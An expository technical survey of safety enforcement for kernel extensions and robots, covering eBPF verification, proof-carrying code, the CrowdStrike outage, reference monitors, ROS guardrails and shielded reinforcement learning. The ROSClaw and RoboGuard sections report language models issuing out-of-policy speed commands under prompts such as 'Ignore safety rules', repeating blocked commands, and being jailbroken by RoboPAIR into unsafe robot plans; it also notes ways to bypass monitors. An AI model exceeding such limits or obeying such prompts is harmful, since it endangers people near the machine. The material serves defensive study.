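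*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier is meant to ensure. A program may use only the memory available to it, must treat data as the correct type, and must eventually stop. It must also release any locks and other resources it takes, avoid undefined operations such as dividing by zero, and stay within its share of the stack, a small area of working memory.

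The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes how the check works. The verifier first examines the program's structure, for example to find instructions that can never run. It then follows the possible paths from the first instruction and simulates, without real inputs, how each instruction affects the registers (the processor's storage slots) and the stack. For each register, it records the type of content and the range of possible values. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier follows both branches, with a minimum of 9 in one and a maximum of 8 in the other. It rejects the program if any path could access memory outside the permitted area. To save time, it skips a path if it has already accepted a more general state at the same instruction.

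This method covers all inputs at once, but it also rejects some harmless programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program has 800 bytes of memory for two records. The first record takes up u bytes, where u lies between 0 and 800. The program then writes the second record from position u onwards and allows it at most 800 − u bytes. The second record can therefore never extend past

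u + (800 − u) = 800

The verifier, however, stores the starting position and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. Adding them gives a range from 0 to 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program because it might write outside its memory. The ranges are correct, but they don't record how the two numbers are related. A loader that recorded only the ranges of a vehicle's speed and protective distance would have the same problem if the vehicle shortened that distance whenever it slowed down. The loader would have to allow for the highest speed together with the shortest distance.

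More precise methods would reject fewer harmless programs, but none can remove the problem entirely. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that a check that finishes before the program runs can enforce only decidable properties, and whether an arbitrary program ever stops is not decidable.

Developers can spend a lot of effort working around false rejections. Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes that developers had made to three eBPF projects because the verifier rejected a safe program. In 27 cases, the program had exceeded the verifier's limits on size or complexity, and developers had to split or simplify it. In another 22, they rewrote the source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier would accept. One system for speeding up a database cache was designed as two programs, but its developers had to split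 it into seven. Jia and colleagues searched specifically for changes of this kind, so their figures don't measure how often false rejections happen.

With Rex, their alternative, developers write kernel programs in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Rex enforces at run time the properties that are hard to establish in advance. For example, a timer stops a program that runs too long, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it will finish. In exchange, users have to trust the Rust compiler and the additional run-time code.

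### What the verifier lets through

Accepting an unsafe program is more dangerous than rejecting a safe one. *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and Bourgeat, 2025) points out that bugs in the verifier can cause both errors. One bug that let unsafe programs through, CVE-2022-23222, appeared after developers added new types of pointer (a value that refers to a place in memory) without updating all the rules for them. An attacker could then load a program that read and wrote memory at will.

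Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, counted 2,766 flaws in eBPF and its official tools between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 520 were in the verifier. Another 222 were in the compiler that translates approved programs into machine code, where a mistake can change how a program behaves. The largest group, 1,851, concerned the run-time part of the system, including kernel functions that the programs call. The verifier can check that a program calls such a function correctly, but this does not help if the function itself is faulty. Most of the entries come from corrections to the kernel's code, not from attacks.

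Programs that the verifier accepts can also have serious faults. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a system for translating eBPF programs into Rust, presents nine classes of bug that get past the verifier. With the help of a language model, the system found and fixed nine such bugs in real programs, and their developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. Some of these faults lie outside the verifier's task. For example, a network filter that discards every message can meet all six requirements Jia and colleagues list.

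### Proof-carrying code

The kernel could avoid many false rejections if it ran a solver, but Cai and colleagues consider this impractical because solvers are slow and would add a lot of code to the kernel. Proof-carrying code moves the work to the program's supplier, who attaches a proof that the program meets the kernel's safety policy. The kernel only checks the proof. Finding a proof can require a long search, but checking one means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel does not have to trust the supplier, because a false proof should fail the check.

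Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a proposed set of changes to Linux, applies this idea to the eBPF verifier. The verifier works as before until it cannot establish that some operation is safe. It then writes down a condition that describes the feared outcome. In the example with 800 bytes:

(0 ≤ u ≤ 800) and (u + (800 − u) > 800)

The first part describes the path through the program, and the second describes the violation. If no value of u satisfies both, the operation is safe. The kernel sends this condition to a solver that runs outside it, with no special privileges, and the solver returns a proof. In essence, the proof simplifies u + (800 − u) to 800 and shows that 800 is not greater than 800. The full proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Twenty of them only handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

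A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, has the compiler prepare the proofs in advance and store them with the program. According to Cai and colleagues, the two systems let the kernel load thousands of safe programs that it used to reject. The same division of labour can work for a single action instead of a whole program.

This approach would also suit the warehouse vehicle's rules. The manufacturer could run the computationally intensive search for realizability and attach the result to the manifest as a table that gives a permitted command for every state in a simplified plant model. The loader would then only have to check that no state in the table violates a rule and that each command leads to another state in the table, whatever people nearby do.

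All of this depends on the proof checker being correct. Cai and colleagues examined the checker for Sun's system, about 5,000 lines of code, and found 13 bugs. Some of its inference rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the supplier's conclusion without testing it. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge proofs that would make the kernel accept unsafe programs.

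Cai and colleagues then built a replacement, Keel, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that it accepts a proof only if the feared outcome is impossible. They also proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel with a proof designed to be slow to check. In tests, Keel rejected the forged proofs. Of 1,891 other proofs, it accepted all those the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones the old checker had rejected, and it was 1.3 times as fast overall. The verifier still has to state the right condition to be proved.

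### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A loader can also run its checks exactly as written and still accept a file that crashes the system. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into repeated restarts, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. The update was a configuration file with patterns for recognizing attacks and contained no program code.

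CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of input values. CrowdStrike's sensor, the software it runs on each computer, compares activity on the machine with patterns from such files. In February 2024, the company added a new kind of pattern for attacks that misuse communication between programs. Its definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

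For months this did no harm. The patterns in the company's tests and in the first files it sent out all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the two new patterns on July 19 was the first to require a specific value in that field. CrowdStrike's validator accepted both patterns because they had the 21 fields listed in the written definition. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because this part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the whole system crashed.

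CrowdStrike's validator had checked the file against an incorrect description of the sensor. A vehicle's loader could make the same mistake in its fourth check. If it looks up "front_scanner" in the manufacturer's parts list instead of among the parts that respond when the vehicle is switched on, it will accept the manifest for a vehicle whose scanner has been removed. Testing did not expose CrowdStrike's mismatch because the tests met the condition without exercising it, much as a vehicle passes a braking test in an empty warehouse where it never has to brake.

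When CrowdStrike builds the sensor, it now checks that the number of inputs matches the definition, and its new tests put a definite value in every field. The company also corrected the validator, and it now sends new files to a small group of computers before releasing them more widely. The sensor itself now runs a check each time it fetches an input, which prevents it from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike had found that this check was missing at the time of the outage. With it, the sensor could have received the same faulty file from the uncorrected validator without crashing the computer.

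## Reference monitors that intercept each command

The check that CrowdStrike added to its sensor runs every time the sensor fetches an input, rather than once when a file arrives. Similarly, every relevant command must pass through a reference monitor, which checks it and can refuse it. On the warehouse vehicle, the monitor would sit between the control software and the motor drive, the electronics that turn the wheels at the commanded speed.

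Robots that use ROS do not get such a check automatically. Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, explain that the current version, ROS 2, can check a setting against a declared range when someone changes it, but has no built-in way to check each published command against one. It can also report that a message is late, but the report does not trigger a fallback. Developers have to build both functions themselves.

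### Anderson's three requirements

The idea comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. A hostile user of such a computer had no need to break in, because they could already run programs on it. Anderson's panel therefore proposed checking every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user was allowed to do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

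- **It is always invoked.** No program may reach a protected resource without passing the check, a condition known as complete mediation. On the vehicle, the monitor must receive the route planner's commands, but also those from the remote control, the charging routine and any diagnostic tool that can turn the wheels.
- **Nobody can tamper with it.** The vehicle's control software must not be able to change the monitor's limits, shut it down or send the motor drive messages in its name.
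- **It is small enough to verify.** Engineers must be able to analyse and test it completely. That is feasible for a program that compares a speed with a distance, but not for a large neural network that recognizes people in camera images.

Anderson showed how a Honeywell computer of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but mostly stopped doing so while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse fully. A monitor that runs as an ordinary program on a robot's main computer has the same problem, because it depends on an even larger operating system.

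Complete mediation depends on how engineers install the monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct decision to allow an action does not show that every action must wait for such a decision. For example, a second cable to the motor drive would let commands bypass even a perfect monitor.

### A security automaton on the vehicle

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Schneider describes how a monitor can apply them with a security automaton, which consists of a set of states and the permitted transitions between them. Before the controlled system takes a step, the monitor looks for a transition from the current state that matches the step. If it finds one, it allows the step and updates the state; otherwise, it blocks the step.

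Suppose the vehicle works in an area with a door, and must not move after the door opens until a worker presses a reset button. The automaton needs two states, "clear" and "held". When the door opens, the state changes to held, and a reset changes it back to clear. Commands to stop have a transition in both states, but commands to move have one only in the clear state. A short run might look like this:

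| Time | Input | State | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | command: 2 m/s | clear | pass |
| 0.05 s | door opens | clear → held | update the state |
| 0.1 s | command: 2 m/s | held, no transition | refuse |
| 0.2 s | command: 0 m/s | held | pass |
| 8.0 s | door closes | held | no change |
| 8.1 s | command: 1 m/s | held, no transition | refuse |
| 20.0 s | reset | held → clear | update the state |
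| 20.1 s | command: 1 m/s | clear | pass |

A monitor that checked only whether the door was open would have let the vehicle move at 8.1 s, even if someone had walked in and the door had closed behind them. The automaton prevents this by storing a single bit. However, a worker who presses the reset button while the door is open still releases the vehicle. Engineers can fix this by allowing a reset to the clear state only if the door is shut.

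Several automata can run side by side, and a command passes only if all of them permit it. Schneider recommends building a policy from simple parts in this way because one large automaton is hard to understand. The vehicle could have one automaton for the door and another for the speed limit. Monitors of this kind can enforce some safety properties, but no other kind of property.

### Refusing a command does not stop the vehicle

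In Schneider's basic scheme, the monitor terminates a program that is about to break a rule. This can prevent a program from leaking a file, because a terminated program cannot send anything. But a vehicle has momentum, and when the monitor blocks the command at 0.1 s, the motor drive may continue with the 2 m/s command it accepted at 0 s. Terminating the control software would be worse, because the command to stop would then never arrive.

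On the forum ROS Answers, prinho (2013) described a real robot that kept driving forward after the last command to move, but stopped if the commands had come through a different channel. According to the accepted answer, ROS does not require the receiving component to stop when commands cease, though this is a common and sensible design choice.

The motor drive therefore needs a command timeout, a period after which it stops acting on a command. ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, a standard component for robots steered by the speed difference between their left and right wheels, has a default timeout of 0.5 s. When a command is too old, the controller replaces it with a speed of zero, according to ROS's change notes. Half a second is too long for the warehouse vehicle, which at full speed would travel 1.0 m before the timeout expired and another 1.0 m while braking. If the last accepted command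 came when a rack was 1.2 m ahead, the vehicle would hit the rack at about 1.8 m/s.

A timeout of 0.1 s would reduce the total to the earlier 1.2 m, provided the brakes act at once. But if the controller also sends a command every 0.1 s, one slightly late message will stop the vehicle unnecessarily. Sending commands more often, for example every 0.02 s, lets the vehicle keep going if a few get lost.

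The monitor should replace a refused command with an order to stop, so that braking does not wait for the timeout. The timeout is still necessary in case the monitor crashes or its cable comes loose.

"Stop" also needs a definition. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists three kinds of stop from an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power, and in category 2 it stops but keeps its power. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* warns that a robot's joints continue to turn through inertia after the power is cut, so the brakes must engage at the same time. A vehicle without power or brakes would also keep rolling.

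Category 1 suits the warehouse vehicle because the vehicle brakes under control and cannot start again by itself. But the control system also has to check that the vehicle is slowing down. Epson's *Safe Stop 1 (SS1)* describes such a check for robot arms, which immediately cuts the motors' torque if the arm does not slow down as it should. Whichever stop is used, the monitor has to begin it while there is still enough room to stop. The simple door automaton cannot determine this, because it checks only the next command and not where the command will lead.

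### ROSRV and monitored actions

*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) presents an early system of monitors for ROS. In the version of ROS it used, components exchange messages on named channels, and any component can publish on any channel. A central program, the Master, tells components how to reach each other. ROSRV puts its own program between the components and the Master, and gives components the address of a monitor instead of each other's addresses. All messages then pass through the monitor, which can drop or change them. Developers do not have to alter the components.

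The researchers tested ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. Their monitor stores whether the gun is at a safe angle and drops the command to fire if it is not. Dropping the command is enough here because the gun does not fire without a trigger message. But the published rule has no timeout for the angle, so if messages about the gun's position stopped, the monitor would keep using the last one.

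In a system with more than ten components, ROSRV added a few milliseconds of delay to messages. At 2 m/s, a delay of 5 ms adds 1 cm to the warehouse vehicle's stopping distance, so the delay is a smaller weakness than ROSRV's failure to fully meet Anderson's requirements. Besides monitoring messages, ROSRV controls which computers may use which channels, but it identifies computers by their network addresses. An attacker can therefore get around these rules by forging an address or running a program on a trusted computer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they had not formally verified the system.

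Newer robots often receive tasks instead of single commands. In ROS 2, one component can send another a goal, such as "drive to the loading dock", and receive progress reports while the other carries it out. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) shows that the difference between refusing and stopping matters here too. If a monitor blocks a progress report because it reveals a violation, the task continues, so the monitor has to cancel the goal to stop the robot. If the monitor refuses a goal before the task begins, it must send back a proper rejection, or the sender will keep waiting for a reply.

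Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested such a monitor on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Separate software packages controlled driving and gripping, and neither took the other's state into account. One rule forbade opening the gripper while the robot was driving. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box it was carrying when a command to open the gripper arrived during the drive. When the monitor was running, it blocked the command and the robot drove on with the box.

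In a separate benchmark with one pair of components, monitoring added about 5 to 8 ms per task. Across all setups, the median was about 17 ms for tasks with the largest outputs. These tasks ran one at a time, and the program that checked them approved everything, so checking real rules could take longer.

### ROSClaw and out-of-policy commands

The need for monitors has grown as developers let language models control robots. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connects such models to ROS 2 through eight tools, including ones for sending a speed and reading a sensor. A validator checks every tool call before it takes effect. If it blocks a call, it gives the model a reason so that the model can try something else. A separate emergency stop works whatever the model does.

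The validator first checks each command against a list of allowed interfaces. On a small wheeled robot, the models could send speeds on one channel, send destinations to the navigation software, and read the sensors. They could not change the robot's settings or call other services. Without such a list, a model could get around a speed limit by using a different channel or changing a setting. The validator then checks that direct speed commands do not exceed 1.0 m/s, or 1.5 radians per second (about 86 degrees per second) for turning.

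To find out how often models try to exceed these limits, the researchers gave four models from early 2026 ten provocative instructions, such as "Ignore safety rules", ten times each:

| Model | Trials with a blocked command | Blocked commands per trial | Typical excess speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 | 1.28 times the limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 | 1.44 times the limit |
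| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 | 1.57 times the limit |

The validator blocked every out-of-policy command, which shows that the mechanism worked. However, the count includes only commands that the policy forbids, so it would not include driving into a wall at 0.9 m/s. Cardenas and colleagues state that avoiding collisions requires additional layers.

Telling a model the limits also helped. When the researchers removed the numeric limits from GPT-5.2's instructions but kept enforcing them, the share of trials with a blocked command rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the share was 14% with the limits in the instructions and 22% without them. After a command was blocked, some models kept repeating it. These loops accounted for 19% of failures on ordinary tasks, and ROSClaw had no automatic way to end them.

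Sending a message to the robot took 5 to 10 ms, while a language model averaged 1.3 to 2.3 s per turn. If the robot held an accepted speed of 1.0 m/s, it would travel 1.3 to 2.3 m before the model's next decision. Cardenas and colleagues therefore leave fast reactions to dedicated controllers.

### RoboGuard and rules for the current scene

Fixed speed limits cannot express a rule such as "do not harm anyone", because what it forbids depends on who and what is nearby. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which translates such rules into temporal logic for the current scene. RoboGuard uses a language model for this step, GPT-4o in the experiments, and gives it the rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the places and objects the robot has detected. The model does not receive the user's instructions, so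 a user cannot directly prompt it to ignore the rules.

For each rule, the model reasons about the scene and writes one or more formulas. In one example, the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway, and the model produces:

- □¬goto(person): never drive to the person.
- □¬inspect(drill): never inspect the drill, which could serve as a weapon.
- □(goto(doorway) → ◇¬goto(doorway)): after driving to the doorway, eventually go somewhere else.

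RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. A second language model, the planner, proposes a plan for the user's task. RoboGuard feeds the plan's actions into the automaton one by one and allows the plan only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. This resembles the door automaton, except that RoboGuard checks a whole plan before the robot carries it out.

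The researchers tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful instructions in three kinds of simulated surroundings. They used RoboPAIR, which automatically finds wordings that trick a language model into controlling a robot dangerously. The robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The share rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the share from 100% to zero in 35 attempts, though with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be several percent. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless tasks, but the researchers tested only ten kinds.

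Ravichandran and colleagues explain that RoboGuard always enforces the formulas it has, so failures come from formulas that are missing or wrong. In one set of simulations, unsafe plans got through in 4.3% of cases. That rate rose to 12.8% when the language model wrote formulas without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random. The automaton is simple enough to meet Anderson's third requirement, but GPT-4o, which writes the formulas, is not.

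Even the successful example contains an error. In the model's explanation of the doorway rule, the robot must leave immediately, but the formula only requires it to leave eventually. A robot that blocked the doorway for an hour before driving on would satisfy the formula.

The formulas also depend on the map. In one test, the researchers told the real robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map showed no person, so RoboGuard had no relevant formula and allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard produced a formula and blocked the plan to drive to them.

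Each RoboGuard check takes one query to the language model and about 4,300 tokens (fragments of text). Ravichandran and colleagues consider this efficient enough to run while the robot works. But if a query took as long as a model's turn in ROSClaw, the warehouse vehicle would travel 2.6 to 4.6 m at full speed during each check. RoboGuard could check the vehicle's planned routes, but the vehicle's motor commands would need a much faster monitor.

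## Shields computed from a model of the system

A shield can block a command because of what it would lead to, which the door automaton cannot do. For each state in a plant model, engineers work out in advance which actions leave the vehicle a way to stay safe from then on. At run time, the shield blocks all other actions.

### The safety game

Engineers treat this computation as a game between the system, which picks the actions, and its environment. The environment is everything the controller does not control, such as people and wet floors, and it may respond in any way the plant model allows. The system wins if the run never reaches an unsafe state. A controller that wins against the worst responses is also safe against all the others, so the game assumes a hostile environment even though real surroundings rarely are hostile.

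A program can solve the game by deleting states:

1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
2. Delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

In symbols, let S be the set of states that are not unsafe. Because the environment has a choice, F(x, u) now stands for the set of all states that can follow action u in state x. Then:

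W₀ = S

Wᵢ₊₁ = {x in Wᵢ : there is an action u with F(x, u) ⊆ Wᵢ}

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely within". Since the sets can only shrink, a model with finitely many states eventually reaches Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ. This final set, W, is called a fixed point, and it is the safe set. From each state in W, some action is certain to keep the system in W, and the same is true in the next state. From a deleted state, the environment can force a violation. The shield therefore permits action u in state x only if F(x, u) ⊆ W.

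### The warehouse vehicle on a grid

Suppose a vehicle is d cells from a rack, where d is a whole number, and its speed v is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step, the vehicle can brake (reduce v by 1), hold its speed or accelerate (raise v by 1). The distance then falls by the new speed, and the vehicle collides if d reaches 0.

The program starts with all states in which d is at least 1. In the first round it deletes d = 1, v = 2, because even braking leaves a speed of 1 and takes the distance to 0. All other states survive. A stationary vehicle can stay where it is, a vehicle at speed 1 can stop at once, and a vehicle at speed 2 with at least two cells ahead can slow to speed 1 and still have a cell left. The second round deletes nothing. The safe set therefore requires d ≥ 1 at speeds 0 and 1, and d ≥ 2 at speed 2. The shield permits these actions:

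| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | brake | (outside the safe set) |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 or more | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

At d = 3 and v = 1, the shield forbids accelerating. That action would lead to d = 1 and v = 2, which is not yet a collision, so a monitor that checked only the next state would allow it. But the vehicle would then hit the rack on the following step even if it braked. From four cells away, the shield permits every available action.

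So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Suppose a wet patch can make the vehicle slide one extra cell in any step it starts at speed 2. The program then also deletes the state d = 2, v = 2, because braking there might end in a collision. The vehicle now needs five cells ahead of it instead of four to accelerate from speed 1 to speed 2, even if the floor is nearly always dry.

The same procedure can show that a specification is unrealizable. If the obstacle is a person who may walk one cell towards the vehicle in each step, the first round deletes every state with d = 1, since the person can close the gap even if the vehicle stands still. The next round deletes every state with d = 2, and so on. On a grid 20 cells long, no states are left after 20 rounds.

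### Offering safe actions or correcting a chosen one

A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, such as "brake, hold" at d = 3 and v = 1. Alternatively, it can check the action the controller chooses and replace that action only if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the first arrangement preemptive and the second post-posed. Newer papers usually call them pre-shields and post-shields.

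A post-shield also works with a controller that engineers cannot modify and that has no information about the shield. But engineers have to decide which action replaces a rejected one. If the controller outputs "accelerate" at d = 3 and v = 1, braking and holding are both safe, and holding is closer to the requested action. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use the safe action numerically closest to the rejected one, but they consider the best choice an open problem. Alshiekh and colleagues let the controller rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

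A pre-shield never has to override the controller, but the controller must be able to choose from a restricted list of actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that many learning algorithms cannot do this without modification. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, though its corrections can bias what the algorithm learns.

### Shielded reinforcement learning

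In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. On a real vehicle, some of those errors would be collisions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielded reinforcement learning to keep an agent safe during and after training. Their shields need a model of only what matters for safety, and they need no information about how the agent learns.

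One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn which water levels save the most energy. Above 93 litres, the shield forbids opening the valve, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no outflow. The game has 602 states, since each state combines the water level with a record of how recently the valve changed. A shield for the warehouse could include the door rule in the same way.

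The researchers tested shields in four settings, all simulated:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured areas in a set order without hitting walls. On a 9 × 9 grid it also had to leave any bomb within two steps, and on a 15 × 9 grid it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 s and 0.6 s.
- **A car.** An agent with a neural network learned to drive around a block. The shield took 2 s to compute and received only the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
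- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the agent's score.
- **The water tank.** The shield took less than 1 s to compute. Agents found the best policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) with and without it, but much sooner with it.

Shielding often sped up learning because the agents wasted less time on dangerous actions. On the larger grid, however, only agents that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the shortest route.

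These settings were small, and the researchers had exact models of the grid worlds. They describe the need for a model as the main drawback of shielding. If the system observes something the model rules out, their construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. Engineers using such a shield on a real machine would want it to trigger a stop instead.

Removing the shield after training is also risky. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe once the shield was removed than policies trained without one. An agent that never experiences the result of a dangerous action has little reason to avoid it. Penalties for blocked actions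 did not solve the problem, so the researchers conclude that the shield has to stay in place.

### Probabilistic shields

The shields described so far allow an action only if it is certain to keep the system in the safe set, which can be too strict. If the plant model allows the brakes to fail in any step, however rarely, the program deletes every state in which the vehicle moves, and the shield keeps the vehicle parked.

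Probabilistic shields use a plant model that assigns a probability to each possible next state, known as a Markov decision process. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action u in state x as:

risk(x, u) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) · r(x′)

The sum runs over all possible next states x′. P(x′ | x, u) is the probability of reaching x′, and r(x′) is the lowest achievable probability of a later violation. The shield permits the action if its risk does not exceed a threshold δ.

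Suppose the extra slide on the wet floor has a probability of 1%. If the vehicle accelerates at d = 4 and v = 1, it reaches d = 2 with v = 2. Its best option is then to brake, but it collides if it slides. The risk of accelerating is therefore 0.01, so a shield permits it with δ = 0.05 but blocks it with δ = 0.001.

In some states, every action may exceed the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits only the least risky actions. Könighofer and colleagues instead set the threshold relative to the best available action, so at least one action always passes.

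### Risk over a whole run

A threshold for single actions does not limit the total risk. If the vehicle accelerates in this way in front of 100 racks, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though a shield with δ = 0.05 permits each action.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that limit the probability of a violation over the whole run. It proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models for which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

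The proof can be illustrated with a warehouse vehicle that is equally likely to be sent down aisle A or aisle B. In each aisle, it can drive carefully and arrive safely, or drive recklessly and be certain to crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one aisle meets this limit, but a policy that is reckless in both always crashes. When the vehicle is about to drive recklessly in A, the shield has no information about what the vehicle would have done in B. A shield that permits reckless driving in both aisles therefore allows the policy that always crashes, while one that forbids it in either aisle interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

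A shield must therefore make an assumption about the runs that did not happen. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour in those runs. It never blocks an acceptable policy but can let the total exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour and keeps to the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a shield that requires certainty.

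They prefer to decide in advance where to use the permitted risk, for example by allowing reckless driving only in A. The program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a controller's past choices and permits each one if the worst-case total stays within the limit. It can also do this during operation, but it must wait until a run ends to update the shield, because an update during a run could break the limit.

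The following results are for a simulated delivery drone on a 13 × 8 grid, with a controller that ignored safety and a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.0% | all |
| certainty required | 0% | 21% |
| threshold for each action | 24.0% | all |
| built from past runs | 20.0% | 66% |
| built during operation | 16.0% | 54% |

The threshold shield had no effect here, while the shield built from past runs used all the permitted risk. But the new shields could also be more restrictive. A more cautious drone controller had a violation probability of only 1.4% without a shield. The threshold shield blocked none of its actions, but the shield built during operation blocked 19% of them.

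### Shields from learned probabilities

Engineers rarely know the exact probability that a vehicle will slide, so they estimate it from tests. If the vehicle does not slide in 100 tests, the simplest estimate is zero, and a shield based on that number would not guard against sliding. When no slides occur, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 31% after 10 tests, about 3.6% after 100, and about 0.02% after 20,000.

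Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields from such intervals. In their version of the game, the environment may choose the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The shield gives the agent a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to each state that might follow. The shield permits the action only if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. Each state's new budget must also be at least as large as the unavoidable risk there.

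In the example with two aisles, an agent with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to aisle A and nothing to aisle B, and then drive recklessly in A but not in B. The agent has to declare its intentions before the aisle is randomly selected, so this shield can permit every acceptable policy. This does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive no such declaration.

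Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits stays within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that the reward an agent loses because of the shield shrinks towards zero as the intervals narrow and the calculation becomes more exact. But even a large sample cannot establish that an event is impossible, so engineers must either know in advance which states can follow each action or assume a minimum probability for every event that can happen.

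The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pac-Man, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The shields based on intervals met the required safety level. Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed that level with small or moderate samples. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required level. The measured safety rates come from 15 test runs for each of three repetitions, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the measurements.

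### Generating a shield automatically

Someone still has to write the plant model, often in a specialized language that few developers of learning systems know. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step for MiniGridSafe, a family of grid worlds that includes slippery tiles and moving opponents. A program translates each grid world's definition into a readable model. Their library, TempestPy, then calculates the risk of every action and connects the shield to standard learning software, all from a Python script.

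In one demonstration, an agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction the tile sloped. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and seldom fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to collect a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava during training. In another, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The model treated the opponent as hostile, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent learned the task quickly, whereas the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

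The translation works because the simulator and the model come from the same definition, so they are always consistent. A real warehouse has no such definition, so its engineers would have to write the model themselves, along with a function that converts sensor readings into the model's states.

### SafeTap: a shield for a walking robot

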